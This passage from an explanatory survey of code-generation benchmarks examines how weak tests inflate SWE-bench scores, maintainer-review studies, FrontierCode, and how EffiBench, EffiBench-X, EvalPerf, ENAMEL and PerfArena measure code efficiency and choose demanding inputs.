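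The effect on the leaderboard was modest. Eleven of 45 agents (systems that let a model work through a task in steps) changed rank. Amazon's agent had led devlo 55.0% to 54.2%, and the two were now tied at 53.6%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led UTBoost, found far more errors. GPT-5 wrote tests for the code that each patch affects, then wrote new patches that looked plausible and passed the existing tests. Three models voted on whether each new patch did the same thing as the developer's. GPT-5 then loosened any test that had rejected a patch judged equivalent, and wrote a new test to catch each patch that had passed but was judged wrong.

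The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches with which the top 30 agents had passed SWE-bench Verified, or about one in five. These are the scores, in percent, of the five agents that had led the leaderboard:

| Agent | Original tests | With UTBoost's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests | Change in rank under SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8 | 77.8 | 62.2 | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4 | 76.8 | 65.4 | 2nd to 1st |
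| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 75.6 | 61.2 | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM | 76.8 | 76.2 | 63.8 | 4th to 3rd |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 75.8 | 61.8 | 5th to 6th |

The fall in scores matters more than the change in ranking. Only 12 tasks originally separated first place from fifth, so almost any change to the tests would have changed the order.

Part of the fall may come from tests that are too strict. The researchers read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them the tests required details of the developer's own patch. They corrected those tests by hand. Without these 53 tasks, the average agent loses 11.2 points instead of 14.6. Some of the remaining tests are also debatable. One Django issue asks for the database password to be passed to another program through an environment variable. An added test uses a password that is not text, and 25 patches that had passed now fail because environment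 variables must be text. Crashing on such a password is a real bug, but the issue, as the paper summarizes it, does not mention non-text passwords, so OpenAI's reviewers might have called the test wide.

The gap between SWE-ABS and UTBoost is also smaller than the SWE-ABS paper suggests. SWE-ABS claims to have strengthened the tests of 251 tasks, 25 times as many as the 10 it credits to UTBoost. UTBoost's own paper reports 26, which would make the ratio about ten. The two papers tested patches from different sets of agents, which may explain part of the difference.

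SWE-bench Pro is hard for models, but its tests have similar weaknesses. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, SWE-ABS's tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

The maintainers who run a software project can reject a patch that passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens ("PRs" are pull requests). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing which were which.

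In METR's study, the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgement was noisy or their standards had changed. After METR adjusted for this, they still rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would.

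METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI checked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether the patches that models had actually written were correct. Even when a task's tests are unfair, a patch that fails them may be wrong. METR's sample is also small.

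*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built around whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", which would stop a maintainer from merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria it meets.

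Several of FrontierCode's checks address faults found in SWE-bench. Where a correct patch might use different function names from the reference solution, a language model edits the tests to match the patch's names, which would prevent failures like those on the pylint task. FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail, since a test that passes there does not detect the bug. Other checks limit which files a patch may change, and a language model judges readability and style. Before a task is accepted, its author tries to get a deliberately bad solution to pass the grading, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference and checks that it passes.

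One C++ task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that all warnings in the project should use. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The text is the same either way, so a test that compares output passes. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, the warning will be split between two places, and the maintainer made this a blocker.

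Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also adds emphasis on thoroughness, meaning requirements that the agent should infer. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This is close to what OpenAI counted as a flaw in the SymPy task, where the tests covered issues that the description left out. The difference is whether a careful programmer could have worked out the extra requirement from the code, and a maintainer has judged this for each FrontierCode task.

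In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, often because reviewers had found subtle edge cases that needed correcting. In one project, Cognition's automated checks found a security vulnerability in the merged code.

Scores are well below those on SWE-bench Verified. At release, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The same three models scored between 47% and 55% on the previous version (1.1). In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

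Outsiders can do little to check FrontierCode's grading, because Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private to prevent contamination. Their headline accuracy figure is also unclear. They describe it in one place as 81% fewer wrong patches accepted than on SWE-bench Pro, and in another as 81% fewer errors of both kinds than on other leading benchmarks. Epoch AI marks the previous version "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*.

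## Comparing generated code with fast human code: EffiBench

A running time of 0.4 seconds for a program that has passed its tests means little on its own, because it depends on the problem, the inputs and the machine. EffiBench therefore runs a human solution to the same problem on the same machine and divides one result by the other. The score depends on how good the human solution is, and it assumes that both programs ran under the same conditions.

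### Problems, solutions and tests

Huang and colleagues started with the LeetCode problems in Hugging Face datasets. They removed duplicates and problems that LeetCode lists as rarely asked in job interviews, which left 2,605. They then used LeetCode's topic labels to keep the 1,146 problems that fall under eleven standard topics from algorithm textbooks, where the choice of method matters most for speed. The largest topics in the finished benchmark are dynamic programming (277 problems), greedy algorithms (243) and sorting (238), and a problem can belong to more than one.

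For each problem, the team took the solution with the most stars on LeetCode's discussion forum as the reference. Many of these solutions run only on LeetCode's site, which supplies certain libraries and data types automatically, so the team added the missing pieces by hand and dropped solutions that depended on software only LeetCode has. That left 1,000 problems, of which LeetCode rates 171 as easy, 589 as medium and 240 as hard. The reference solutions average 14.6 lines, about twice as long as those in MBPP.

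EffiBench's conference abstract describes the reference solutions as having the best efficiency on LeetCode's leaderboard, but the team selected them by stars, which users may also give for a clear explanation. Most of the references are probably fast, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that each one is the fastest known.

When Huang and colleagues asked models to write test cases directly, only 5.9% to 8.2% of the expected answers were correct for two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, and about 14% for GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo. They instead had GPT-3.5-turbo write a test generator for each problem, and corrected the generators where necessary. Each generator makes up a random input, runs a working solution on it and records the answer. EffiBench supplies 100 of these tests per problem, and a program being tested has 10 seconds to finish.

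The prompt for the generators specified a range of input sizes, but the one example in the paper produces only tiny inputs. For the problem of finding the longest stretch of a text with no repeated character, the generator picks a random text of 0 to 10 characters. On ten characters, a slow method that checks every stretch needs a few dozen checks, which takes microseconds.

### The measures

For each correct program, EffiBench records the execution time over all its tests, the peak memory and the total memory. Total memory is the area under the curve of memory use over time. A program that holds 50 megabytes (MB) for 0.2 seconds uses 10 megabyte-seconds, and one that holds 50 MB for 0.4 seconds uses 20.

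EffiBench also divides each quantity by the reference solution's value and averages the results. For time, this gives the normalised execution time:

normalised execution time = (1/N) × Σ (T_generated / T_reference)

Here N is the number of the model's programs that passed every test, and the sum runs over those programs. A value of 1 means the generated programs are as fast as the references on average, and 3 means they take three times as long.

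Total memory partly overlaps with the other two measures, because a program that runs longer also holds its memory for longer. GPT-4's programs averaged 3.12 times the reference solution's running time and 1.92 times its peak memory. Multiplying these ratios gives about 6.0, close to the 6.36 that Huang and colleagues report for total memory.

The efficiency averages exclude programs that fail a test. This is reasonable for wrong programs, whose speed doesn't matter, but the rule also excludes very slow programs. The reference solutions take around 0.13 seconds on average, so a program about 80 times slower than a typical reference reaches the 10-second limit and counts as a failure. The slowest programs therefore lower a model's pass@1 but don't affect its efficiency figures.

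### Results from 2024

Huang and colleagues tested 42 models, 35 of them open (anyone can download them) and seven closed. All are now several generations old. GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long as the references on average and 13.89 times as long in the worst case. Their total memory was 6.36 times the reference's on average and 43.92 times at worst. These are the figures for the closed models, where the last column covers only the 210 problems that all seven solved:

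| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Normalised time | Worst case | Normalised peak memory | Normalised time, 210 shared problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-preview | 65.4 | 3.19 | 27.00 | 1.93 | 3.10 |
| GPT-4 | 50.8 | 3.12 | 13.89 | 1.92 | 3.06 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 49.3 | 3.40 | 68.71 | 1.94 | 3.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 46.4 | 3.22 | 46.70 | 1.92 | 3.05 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.2 | 3.22 | 17.43 | 1.91 | 3.20 |
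| Claude 3 Haiku | 42.9 | 3.28 | 28.75 | 1.91 | 3.27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | 42.3 | 3.18 | 27.70 | 1.91 | 3.10 |

The paper's main example of waste comes from dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller versions of it. The task is to count the ways of arranging the numbers 1 to n that have exactly k inverse pairs, meaning pairs in which the larger number comes first. Inserting the number i into an arrangement of the smaller numbers adds between 0 and i − 1 inverse pairs, depending on where it goes. So if f(i, j) is the number of arrangements of the first i numbers with j inverse pairs, then

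f(i, j) = f(i−1, j) + f(i−1, j−1) + … + f(i−1, j−i+1)

where terms with a negative second number count as zero. With two numbers there is one arrangement with no inverse pairs and one with a single pair, so the row for i = 2 is 1, 1. The row for i = 3 is then 1, 2, 2, 1.

Each row of the table depends only on the one before it, but GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 kept the whole table in memory. The reference solution keeps a single row and a list of running totals, which also reduce each long sum to one subtraction. When n and k are both 1,000, it stores about two thousand numbers instead of a million.

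Huang and colleagues report that the generated program used 70.62 times as much total memory as the reference. Most of that gap must come from running time, because this model's peak memory did not exceed 2.05 times the reference's on any problem. Its worst time ratio, 27.70, also came from a dynamic-programming problem, and probably from this same program. Storing the full table wastes memory, but it doesn't explain such a slowdown, since both programs as printed calculate about n × k entries.

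### Averages over different problems

EffiBench averages each model's results over only the problems that model solved, so the figures for different models cover different sets of problems. StarCoder2-15B ranks as the most efficient of the 42 models, with a normalised time of 2.59, but its pass@1 is 0.7%, so it solved only about 7 of the 1,000 problems, five of them easy. GPT-4-turbo-preview's normalised time of 3.19 is an average over about 654 problems, 132 of which LeetCode rates as hard.

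The measures also give conflicting results for StarCoder2-15B. Its programs averaged 0.43 seconds, slower than GPT-4's 0.37 and among the slowest in the study. With so few programs, one or two problems that need a lot of computation can determine both figures.

Averages over hundreds of problems are steadier, but a few extreme programs can still move them. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 looks like the least efficient closed model, averaging 3.40 times the reference's time. It solved about 493 problems, and its worst program, which took 68.71 times as long as the reference, raises that average by 0.13. Without that program, the model would be level with Claude 3 Haiku.

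A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that every compared model solved. Huang and colleagues did this for the seven closed models, since the open ones had too few solved problems in common. On the 210 shared problems, GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 moved from last to third, and all seven models were between 3.05 and 3.27. The five OpenAI models were between 3.05 and 3.10, too close to rank against one another.

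The common set is itself biased towards easy problems, because it contains only those that the weakest model could solve. Models may differ least in efficiency on these problems. The set also shrinks as models are added. The seven closed models solved between 423 and 654 problems each but had only 210 in common.

### Why almost every model scores about 3

The ratios in EffiBench are oddly uniform across models, from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that solved 45 problems to GPT-4-turbo-preview. Normalised times run from 2.59 to 3.44 and normalised peak memory from 1.71 to 2.08. Almost no correct program matched its reference. For each of the seven closed models, at most 0.23% of correct programs were faster than the human solution, even though many easy problems have one obvious answer that a person and a model would write in nearly the same way.

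Huang and colleagues suspect that the training data makes generated code slower. Models learn from public code, most of which is correct but not fast. That could explain why models write slower programs on average, but it's hard to see how it would make nearly every program slower by a similar factor.

The paper's appendix points towards another explanation. As well as averaging the ratios, it gives each closed model's total time divided by the references' total time for the same problems, and does the same for peak memory. Dividing a model's average by this ratio gives the average for its reference solutions:

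| Model | Average time, generated (s) | Average time, reference (s) | Difference (s) | Average peak memory, generated (MB) | Average peak memory, reference (MB) | Difference (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-preview | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 57.1 | 33.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 58.9 | 35.5 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 59.3 | 35.7 | 23.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 60.2 | 37.2 | 23.0 |
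| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 60.5 | 37.6 | 22.9 |

Each model's programs took about a quarter of a second longer than the reference solutions and used about 23 MB more memory, regardless of which problems the model solved. Inefficient algorithms would not produce such a constant difference. The generated programs more likely had some extra overhead, such as libraries loaded at the start. This explanation is inferred from the published figures and is not a finding of the paper.

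Results from another benchmark, HumanEval+, support it. Huang and colleagues ran 17 open models' programs for its tasks through the same software, and the generated programs took between 0.71 and 1.08 times as long as the references. Both kinds of program used around 60 MB of memory at peak. HumanEval+'s references are much simpler than EffiBench's, yet they used far more memory than the 33 to 38 MB in the table. The simpler tasks could explain the similar times but not the higher memory use, which suggests that the references ran with the same overhead as the generated programs.

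For GPT-3.5-turbo-0301, the normalised time rose from 2.36 with 10 tests to 3.18 with 100 and 3.95 with 1,000. A fixed startup time cannot fully explain the gap, because its effect would shrink as the number of tests grew, so the normalised time would fall. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise to the wider range of cases in a larger set of tests. The time spent reading and checking each test could have the same effect if it were longer for the generated programs.

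The results also changed between versions of the paper, which is another reason for caution. An early version, covering 21 models, gave GPT-4-turbo a normalised time of 1.69, while the final version gave GPT-4-turbo-preview 3.19. The ranking of topics changed too. In the early version, GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 did badly on depth-first search, a way of exploring a network by following each path to its end, with a normalised time of 3.56. In the final version, its time on that topic was 2.91, its best on any of the eleven topics.

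Much of the measured ratio is shared by all programs, so real inefficiency is hard to see. One EffiBench problem asks for the fewest moves that open a four-wheel combination lock while avoiding certain positions. GPT-3.5-turbo-0301's program searches outwards from the starting position. The reference searches from both the start and the target until the two searches meet, so it checks far fewer positions. The generated program used 50.1 megabyte-seconds and the reference used 7.5, a ratio of 6.7. The model's average ratio over all its correct programs was 6.5, so a clearly inferior method scored about the same as a typical program.

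*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) ran each task in four benchmarks, including EffiBench, 30 times to re-examine the benchmarks' results statistically.

### Results on other machines

Dividing by the reference's time is supposed to make results comparable between computers, since a slower machine slows both programs. Huang and colleagues checked this by running the closed models' programs and the references in six environments, with three processors and several versions of Python. They describe the changes in results between environments as slight. Repeated runs in a single environment agreed closely. For example, the normalised time was 3.17 or 3.18 in all five runs of GPT-3.5-turbo-0301's programs.

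The results from the six environments support a weaker conclusion. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 came last in all of them, and normalised peak memory hardly changed. But GPT-4 had the lowest normalised time only in the environment used for the main results. GPT-3.5-turbo-0301's normalised time fell from 3.18 in that environment to 2.27 on another processor with the same Python version, while GPT-4's fell only from 3.12 to 2.70. These shifts are larger than the gaps between the models on the common set.

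Some of the variation probably doesn't come from the programs themselves. When Huang and colleagues replaced Python 3.10 with Python 3.9 on the same processor, GPT-3.5-turbo-0301's normalised time dropped from 2.77 to 2.40, while GPT-3.5-turbo-0613's stayed at about 2.8. Changing the Python version should affect programs from two versions of the same model similarly, so other activity on the machine may have differed between the runs. The team offers to run other researchers' programs on its own server so that all programs are tested under the same conditions.

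### EffiBench-X: more languages and newer problems

EffiBench-X, which Qing and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, shares several authors with EffiBench. It covers six languages instead of one, and its 623 problems come from five programming sites: 338 from LeetCode, 149 from AtCoder, 93 from CodeChef, 33 from Aizu and 10 from Codeforces. Most LeetCode problems require a single function. Many of the others require a complete program that reads its input as text and prints the answer, so their measured time includes reading and printing.

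To limit contamination, Qing and colleagues selected problems released after October 2023, when the training data of models such as GPT-4o ended. EffiBench had no such cut-off date. The protection from a cut-off date weakens over time, and it was already doubtful for some models in the 2025 study.

The human solutions come from discussion forums, accepted submissions on the contest sites and public datasets. Where the team found several for a problem, they used the fastest as the baseline for time, the one with the lowest peak for peak memory, and the one with the smallest total for total memory. A generated program may therefore be compared with up to three human programs. Qing and colleagues describe the baseline as an optimised standard rather than the average human's performance.

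When a problem had no human solution in a given language, the team had OpenAI's o3-mini translate one from another language, with instructions to keep the same algorithm and add no improvements. They submitted the solutions to the original sites where possible and kept those the sites accepted. A faithful translation can still be slower than what an expert in the language would write, because each language has its own fast ways of doing things. Slower baselines would make models look better in languages with many translated solutions, so comparisons between languages are less certain.

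Models also write EffiBench-X's tests. For each problem, a model writes a generator, which produces 100 tests, and a checker, which can accept a correct answer in a different order. The team ran the reference solutions on the tests and had a model repair any surrounding code that caused a failure. The generators worked on the first attempt for 82% of problems. The tests run every line and branch of the reference solutions, but EvalPlus showed that branch coverage is a weak guide to how many errors tests will catch.

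The scoring also changed. A program's time score is the human solution's time divided by the program's own, with a maximum of 1, and a program that fails any test scores 0. A model's time score is the average over all 623 problems, as a percentage. Peak and total memory are scored the same way.

Suppose a model attempts three problems, and the human solution to each takes one second. The model's first program takes two seconds and scores 0.5. Its second takes half a second and scores 1, the maximum. Its third gives a wrong answer and scores 0. The model's EffiBench-X score is the average, 50%. EffiBench would leave out the wrong program and average the other two time ratios, 2 and 0.5, for a normalised time of 1.25.

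A model's score can't exceed its pass@1, so a model can no longer do well by solving only seven problems, as StarCoder2-15B did. But the score mixes correctness with speed. The open model Qwen3-32B had the highest time score in the study, about 62%. It failed about 30% of the problems and averaged about 88% on those it solved, so the 62% doesn't mean its programs ran at 62% of human speed.

Because the ratios are capped at 1, they don't show when a program beat the human baseline. Qing and colleagues also calculated them without the cap, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs were faster than the baseline on about 21% of tasks. Its median ratio was 0.97, so its typical program was nearly as fast as the best human one. Even GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, had a median of 0.77, or 1.3 times the human time. The two benchmarks test different models and problems, and a median is less sensitive to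 outliers than EffiBench's average. Still, results this close to human speed make it less likely that nearly every model's code was really three times slower in 2024.

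## Choosing tasks and inputs that separate fast programs from slow ones

A benchmark that measures efficiency needs performance-exercising inputs, which are large or awkward enough that a slow program takes noticeably longer than a fast one. On a ten-character text, like those in EffiBench's example generator, a slow method finishes about as quickly as a fast one. The benchmark also needs tasks that have both fast and slow solutions, since no input will separate two programs that add a pair of numbers.

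EvalPerf uses a language model to write programs that generate inputs, ENAMEL uses inputs designed by a human expert, and PerfArena filters existing public problems and tests.

### Why a large input can still be an easy one

Small inputs hide the difference between slow and fast programs, as HumanEval's Fibonacci task showed, partly because very short runs are hard to time. Liu and colleagues timed each of their correct programs five times on a desktop computer with no unnecessary processes running, and the shortest runs still varied most relative to their duration.

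For many tasks, how long a program takes depends on more than the size of its input. A simple way to check whether a number n is prime is to divide it by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to the square root of n, stopping as soon as a division comes out exactly. For 1,000,000, the program stops after one division, but for 999,983, the largest prime below a million, it makes nearly a thousand. Most large numbers need few divisions, because 77% of all whole numbers are divisible by a number from 2 to 7. Only about one number in 14 near a million is prime, so a handful of random tests may not include a large prime and may never make the program do its full work.

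Qiu and colleagues tried this on HumanEval's task 31, which asks whether a number is prime. They scored two programs, once on random inputs and once on inputs their expert had designed. On their scale, 1 means as fast as the expert's solution, and a wrong program gets 0.

| Program | Score on random inputs | Score on the expert's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but slow, trying every possible divisor | 0.91 | 0.17 |
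| Fermat test, fast but wrong for certain numbers | 1.25 | 0.00 |

With random inputs, the wrong program ranked first, ahead of even the expert's solution. Carmichael numbers can fool the Fermat test, but there are only 43 of them below a million, so a random test will almost never include one.

Searching for a word in a text has the same problem. The brute-force method tries the word at each position in the text, comparing letters until two differ. In random text the first letter usually differs, so the method makes at most a little over 10,000 comparisons on a text of 10,000 letters. If the text is 10,000 copies of "a" and the word is 999 copies of "a" followed by a "b", each attempt fails only at the last letter, and the method makes about nine million comparisons.

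### EvalPerf: a model writes the input generator

Liu and colleagues built EvalPerf from the 563 tasks of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They first collected correct solutions by sampling 50 programs per task from each of 21 open models and keeping those that passed EvalPlus's tests.

They then had DeepSeekCoder-33B, an open code model, write 16 candidate generators for each task. A generator is a short Python function that takes a number called the scale and returns an input, and a larger scale should give an input that takes longer to process. They used generators because a few lines of code can build a list of a million numbers, which is too long for a model to write out.

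The prompt contains two worked examples and the reference solution of the new task. Before writing any code, the model describes the input format, estimates how the solution's time and memory grow, and identifies what kind of input would be slow. In the paper's example, which is again primality, the slow inputs are "large prime numbers". The generator counts down from the scale until it reaches a prime, so a scale of 1,000 gives 997.

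The reference solution in that example has a bug. Its loop stops one number short of the square root, so it accepts 9 and 25 as primes. This does little harm here, because the loop runs to its end on such a number, as it does on a prime.

To choose an input size, the team starts at a scale of 2 and doubles it, running the correct solutions on each new input, until any of them takes 20 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory. The slowest correct solution therefore limits the input size for all the others. If a naive Fibonacci program were among them, the doubling would reach n = 32, which requires about seven million calls, and stop at 64, which requires about 34 trillion. At n = 32, a loop runs too quickly to be distinguished from a faster method. EvalPlus's tests would probably reject this program, but the same problem arises in any task where a very slow solution passes the tests.

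Even the best generator can't make every task useful, so the team filters the tasks too. They measure cost by counting machine instructions and drop a task if any correct solution needs 10,000 or fewer, roughly what it takes to print "hello world". They then sort a task's solutions from slowest to fastest and look for gaps. A new cluster begins wherever the cost falls by more than

20% + √(10,000 / t)

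where t is the instruction count of the slower program at the gap. For a program with 10 million instructions the threshold is about 23%, and for one with 100,000 it is about 52%, because small measurements are less reliable. Suppose six solutions take 100, 95, 60, 58, 20 and 5 million instructions. The falls from 95 to 60, from 60 or so to 20, and from 20 to 5 are large enough, which makes four clusters. Four is the minimum for a task to stay in EvalPerf.

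To test the generators, the team put the most demanding of EvalPlus's own inputs through the same filter:

| Tasks remaining | With EvalPerf's inputs | With EvalPlus's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 563 | 563 |
| With at least 10 correct solutions | 342 | 342 |
| Every solution above 10,000 instructions | 271 | 204 |
| At least four speed clusters | 121 | 25 |

EvalPlus's inputs require enough computation on 204 tasks, nearly as many as the generators' inputs do. But they distinguish fast programs from slow ones on only 12% of those tasks, compared with 45% for EvalPerf's inputs. This is consistent with how EvalPlus makes its inputs, since small mutations rarely turn a short list into a very long one.

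The largest cut, made before any input is run, removes the 221 tasks for which the models did not produce ten correct programs. Some of those are probably the hard tasks on which the choice of algorithm matters most.

### ENAMEL: levels that stop one algorithm at a time

Qiu and colleagues started with HumanEval's 164 tasks and removed the 22 that take constant time regardless of input size. Programs for those tasks run too briefly to time, and every model does well on them. They kept the other 142, even those that looked easy, because an easy task can become hard when the input is large.

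A single very large input would make most programs run out of time, and a terrible program would then look the same as a decent one. ENAMEL therefore has levels of increasing size, all with the same time limit, which is twice what the expert's solution needs on its slowest test. A program that exceeds the limit at one level skips the rest. It still counts as correct if it passed level 0, which has small but tricky inputs that catch wrong programs. The Fibonacci task has these levels:

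| Level | Largest n | Slowest method meant to pass | Method it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Naive recursion | None (checks correctness) |
| 1 | 30 | Loop that adds one number at a time | Naive recursion, with about 2.7 million calls |
| 2 | 9,000 | Matrix exponentiation | The loop |
| 3 | 10,000 | Doubling | Matrix exponentiation |

Doubling uses the fact that two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers are enough to jump to a position twice as far along:

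F(2k) = F(k) × (2F(k+1) − F(k))

F(2k+1) = F(k)² + F(k+1)²

The 5th and 6th Fibonacci numbers are 5 and 8, so the 10th is 5 × (16 − 5) = 55 and the 11th is 25 + 64 = 89. Reaching the 10,000th takes 14 such rounds instead of 10,000 additions. Matrix exponentiation also needs about 14 rounds, but each one takes more arithmetic because it involves multiplying small matrices.

Levels 2 and 3 are very close together. Going from 9,000 to 10,000 adds little to a program's running time, so level 3 can only stop a program that was already near the time limit at level 2. Whether a given matrix program finishes within the limit may well depend on the machine and the version of Python. The jump from 30 to 9,000 separates fast programs from slow ones much more reliably.

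Placing the levels requires an expert who knows which algorithms exist. For each task, the expert designed the best algorithm they could, then wrote several versions of it and kept the fastest. Task 40 in HumanEval is to determine whether any three different elements of a list add up to zero. The HumanEval+ reference solution tries every group of three, which is 166 million groups for a list of 1,000. The expert's solution goes through the 499,500 pairs and looks up whether the list contains the number that would bring each pair's sum to zero.

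ChatGPT drafted the test generators. The expert then checked each task for special cases or a worst case that random inputs would miss, and added them. Qiu and colleagues had examined the generators in EffiBench and Mercury, which a model also wrote, and found that their tests were mostly random.

The ENAMEL team rejected cheaper sources of reference solutions. Contest sites publish their solutions, which end up in models' training data. Crowdworkers' quality is hard to guarantee. Model-written solutions were too slow to set a high standard. The objection to contest sites now applies to ENAMEL too, because its tasks were public from the start and its expert solutions have been public since 2024. The team also acknowledges that nobody can guarantee an expert's solution is the fastest possible, and that the method is hard to scale up. One suggestion is to work with private programming competitions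 that do not publish their solutions.

### PerfArena: filtering what is already public

PerfArena, from November 2026, has two sets of tasks. Rua and colleagues chose the larger one from 1,973 LeetCode problems, using the run times of programs that LeetCode's users had submitted. For each problem they submitted a working Python program, which gave them access to the site's run-time statistics for accepted Python submissions. They kept a problem if it met three conditions:

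- The median run time is at least 10 milliseconds.
- The 95th percentile (a slow submission) is at least 10 milliseconds above the 10th (a fast one).
- The run times fall into at least 15 of the intervals in LeetCode's chart, since percentiles are crude with fewer.

The team also dropped problems that LeetCode could not time reliably, which left 886, and then those that only paying users can see, which left 864. It ranked these by the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 10th and took the top 33 from each of LeetCode's difficulty ratings (easy, medium and hard), 99 in total.

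A ratio is useful because it does not depend on how many tests LeetCode runs for each problem, but it favours problems with a very small 10th-percentile runtime. A problem whose fast and slow submissions take 5 and 60 milliseconds has a ratio of 12. One whose submissions take 200 and 1,200 milliseconds has a ratio of only 6, although the gap is far larger and easier to measure. Rua and colleagues acknowledge that some problems may rank high for this reason.

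Another weakness is that the statistics cover only Python. When the 13 models in the study solved the same problem in Python, their slowest correct program typically took 2.12 times as long to run as their fastest, compared with 1.75 times in C#. However, problems with a wide spread of run times in Python also tend to have one in the other languages.

The tests come from LeetCodeDataset, a public collection with 9,188 usable cases for the 99 problems. Measuring all of them for every model and language would take too long, and many make a program do the same kind of work. The team reduced them like this:

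1. They capped each problem at 100 cases and ran each case repeatedly for 0.3 seconds, which worked for 8,063 cases.
2. During each run they read six hardware counters, which are tallies that the processor keeps of events such as instructions executed, wrong guesses about which branch comes next, and data missing from its fast memory.
3. They grouped cases with similar counts, choosing the number of groups that separated most cleanly, and kept the most central case in each.
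4. They also kept the case that used the most energy, since an inefficient program shows its cost on the heaviest input, and added unlike cases until each problem had at least five.

This left 501 cases, or 6.2% of the original set. Each is weighted by the share of the original cases that it most resembles, so the weighted average approximates the average over the full set.

The reduction seems safe for ranking models. On ten problems in Python and C++, the team also measured every model's program on all the profiled cases. Of 1,560 run-time comparisons between two models' programs, 85% had the same outcome with the reduced cases as with the full set. Most of the rest changed between a tie and a win, and only 1.5% reversed. However, the averages can be off by a lot, as much as 67% on one problem.

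The check shows that the small set behaves like the full set, but not that the full set is demanding enough. Rua and colleagues describe its cases as small, and a single call may last only microseconds. LeetCode's statistics came from its own judge, which runs different tests, so a problem may have been chosen for PerfArena because of large LeetCode inputs that PerfArena never runs.

The smaller set avoids this. It consists of ten programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a long-running comparison of programming languages. Most of them take one number that sets the amount of work. The team picked a number for which a C++ program runs for about a second or more and a Python program still finishes within the 20 minutes allowed for a measurement job. No number suits both languages well because their speeds differ so much. On one program, the typical Python solution takes 51 times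 as long as the typical C++ one.

### Generated, expert-written or platform-derived

| | Model-written generators (EvalPerf) | Expert-written inputs (ENAMEL) | Existing problems and tests (PerfArena's LeetCode set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of adding tasks | Mostly computing time | Expert work on every task | Low, if the site shares its statistics |
| Worst cases | Found if the model thinks of them | Built on purpose | Only those already in the tests |
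| Tasks that survive | Those where models' programs differ in speed | All except constant-time tasks | Those where users' Python programs differ most |

The last row matters most for interpreting a score. EvalPerf keeps a task only if the 2024 models' programs fall into several speed clusters. If every model writes the same slow program, EvalPerf drops the task, even though it would show a weakness the models share. ENAMEL can keep such a task. Its task 36 is to count how often the digit 7 appears in the numbers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. Two strong open models of 2024 went through the numbers one by one, while the expert's solution works digit by digit, so its number of steps grows only with the number of digits in n.

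Dropping these tasks is sensible for ranking models, because a task on which every model is equally slow cannot change the order. But it seriously biases comparisons with good human code, making models look better than they are. Task selection can also make the gaps between models larger than they are on ordinary code, as it probably does in PerfArena, whose 99 problems are the 11% with the widest spread among those that passed its filters.

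Contamination is another drawback of using public problems. Rua and colleagues consider it almost certain that PerfArena's problems and many of their fastest solutions are in the models' training data.

Among these methods, an expert's time is probably best spent checking the worst cases in model-written generators, which take little effort to produce but fail when they miss a worst case. ENAMEL's expert already worked from ChatGPT's drafts. These methods don't guarantee strong enough inputs, and *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* argues that some benchmarks may still be unable to show that one program is faster than another.

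### Choosing tasks for memory

A task that separates programs by speed may not separate them by memory use. On PerfArena's LeetCode problems, which the team chose by run time, no model's programs used significantly less memory than another's. Rua and colleagues suspect that the language's own software takes up most of the memory on such small inputs, hiding the differences between solutions.

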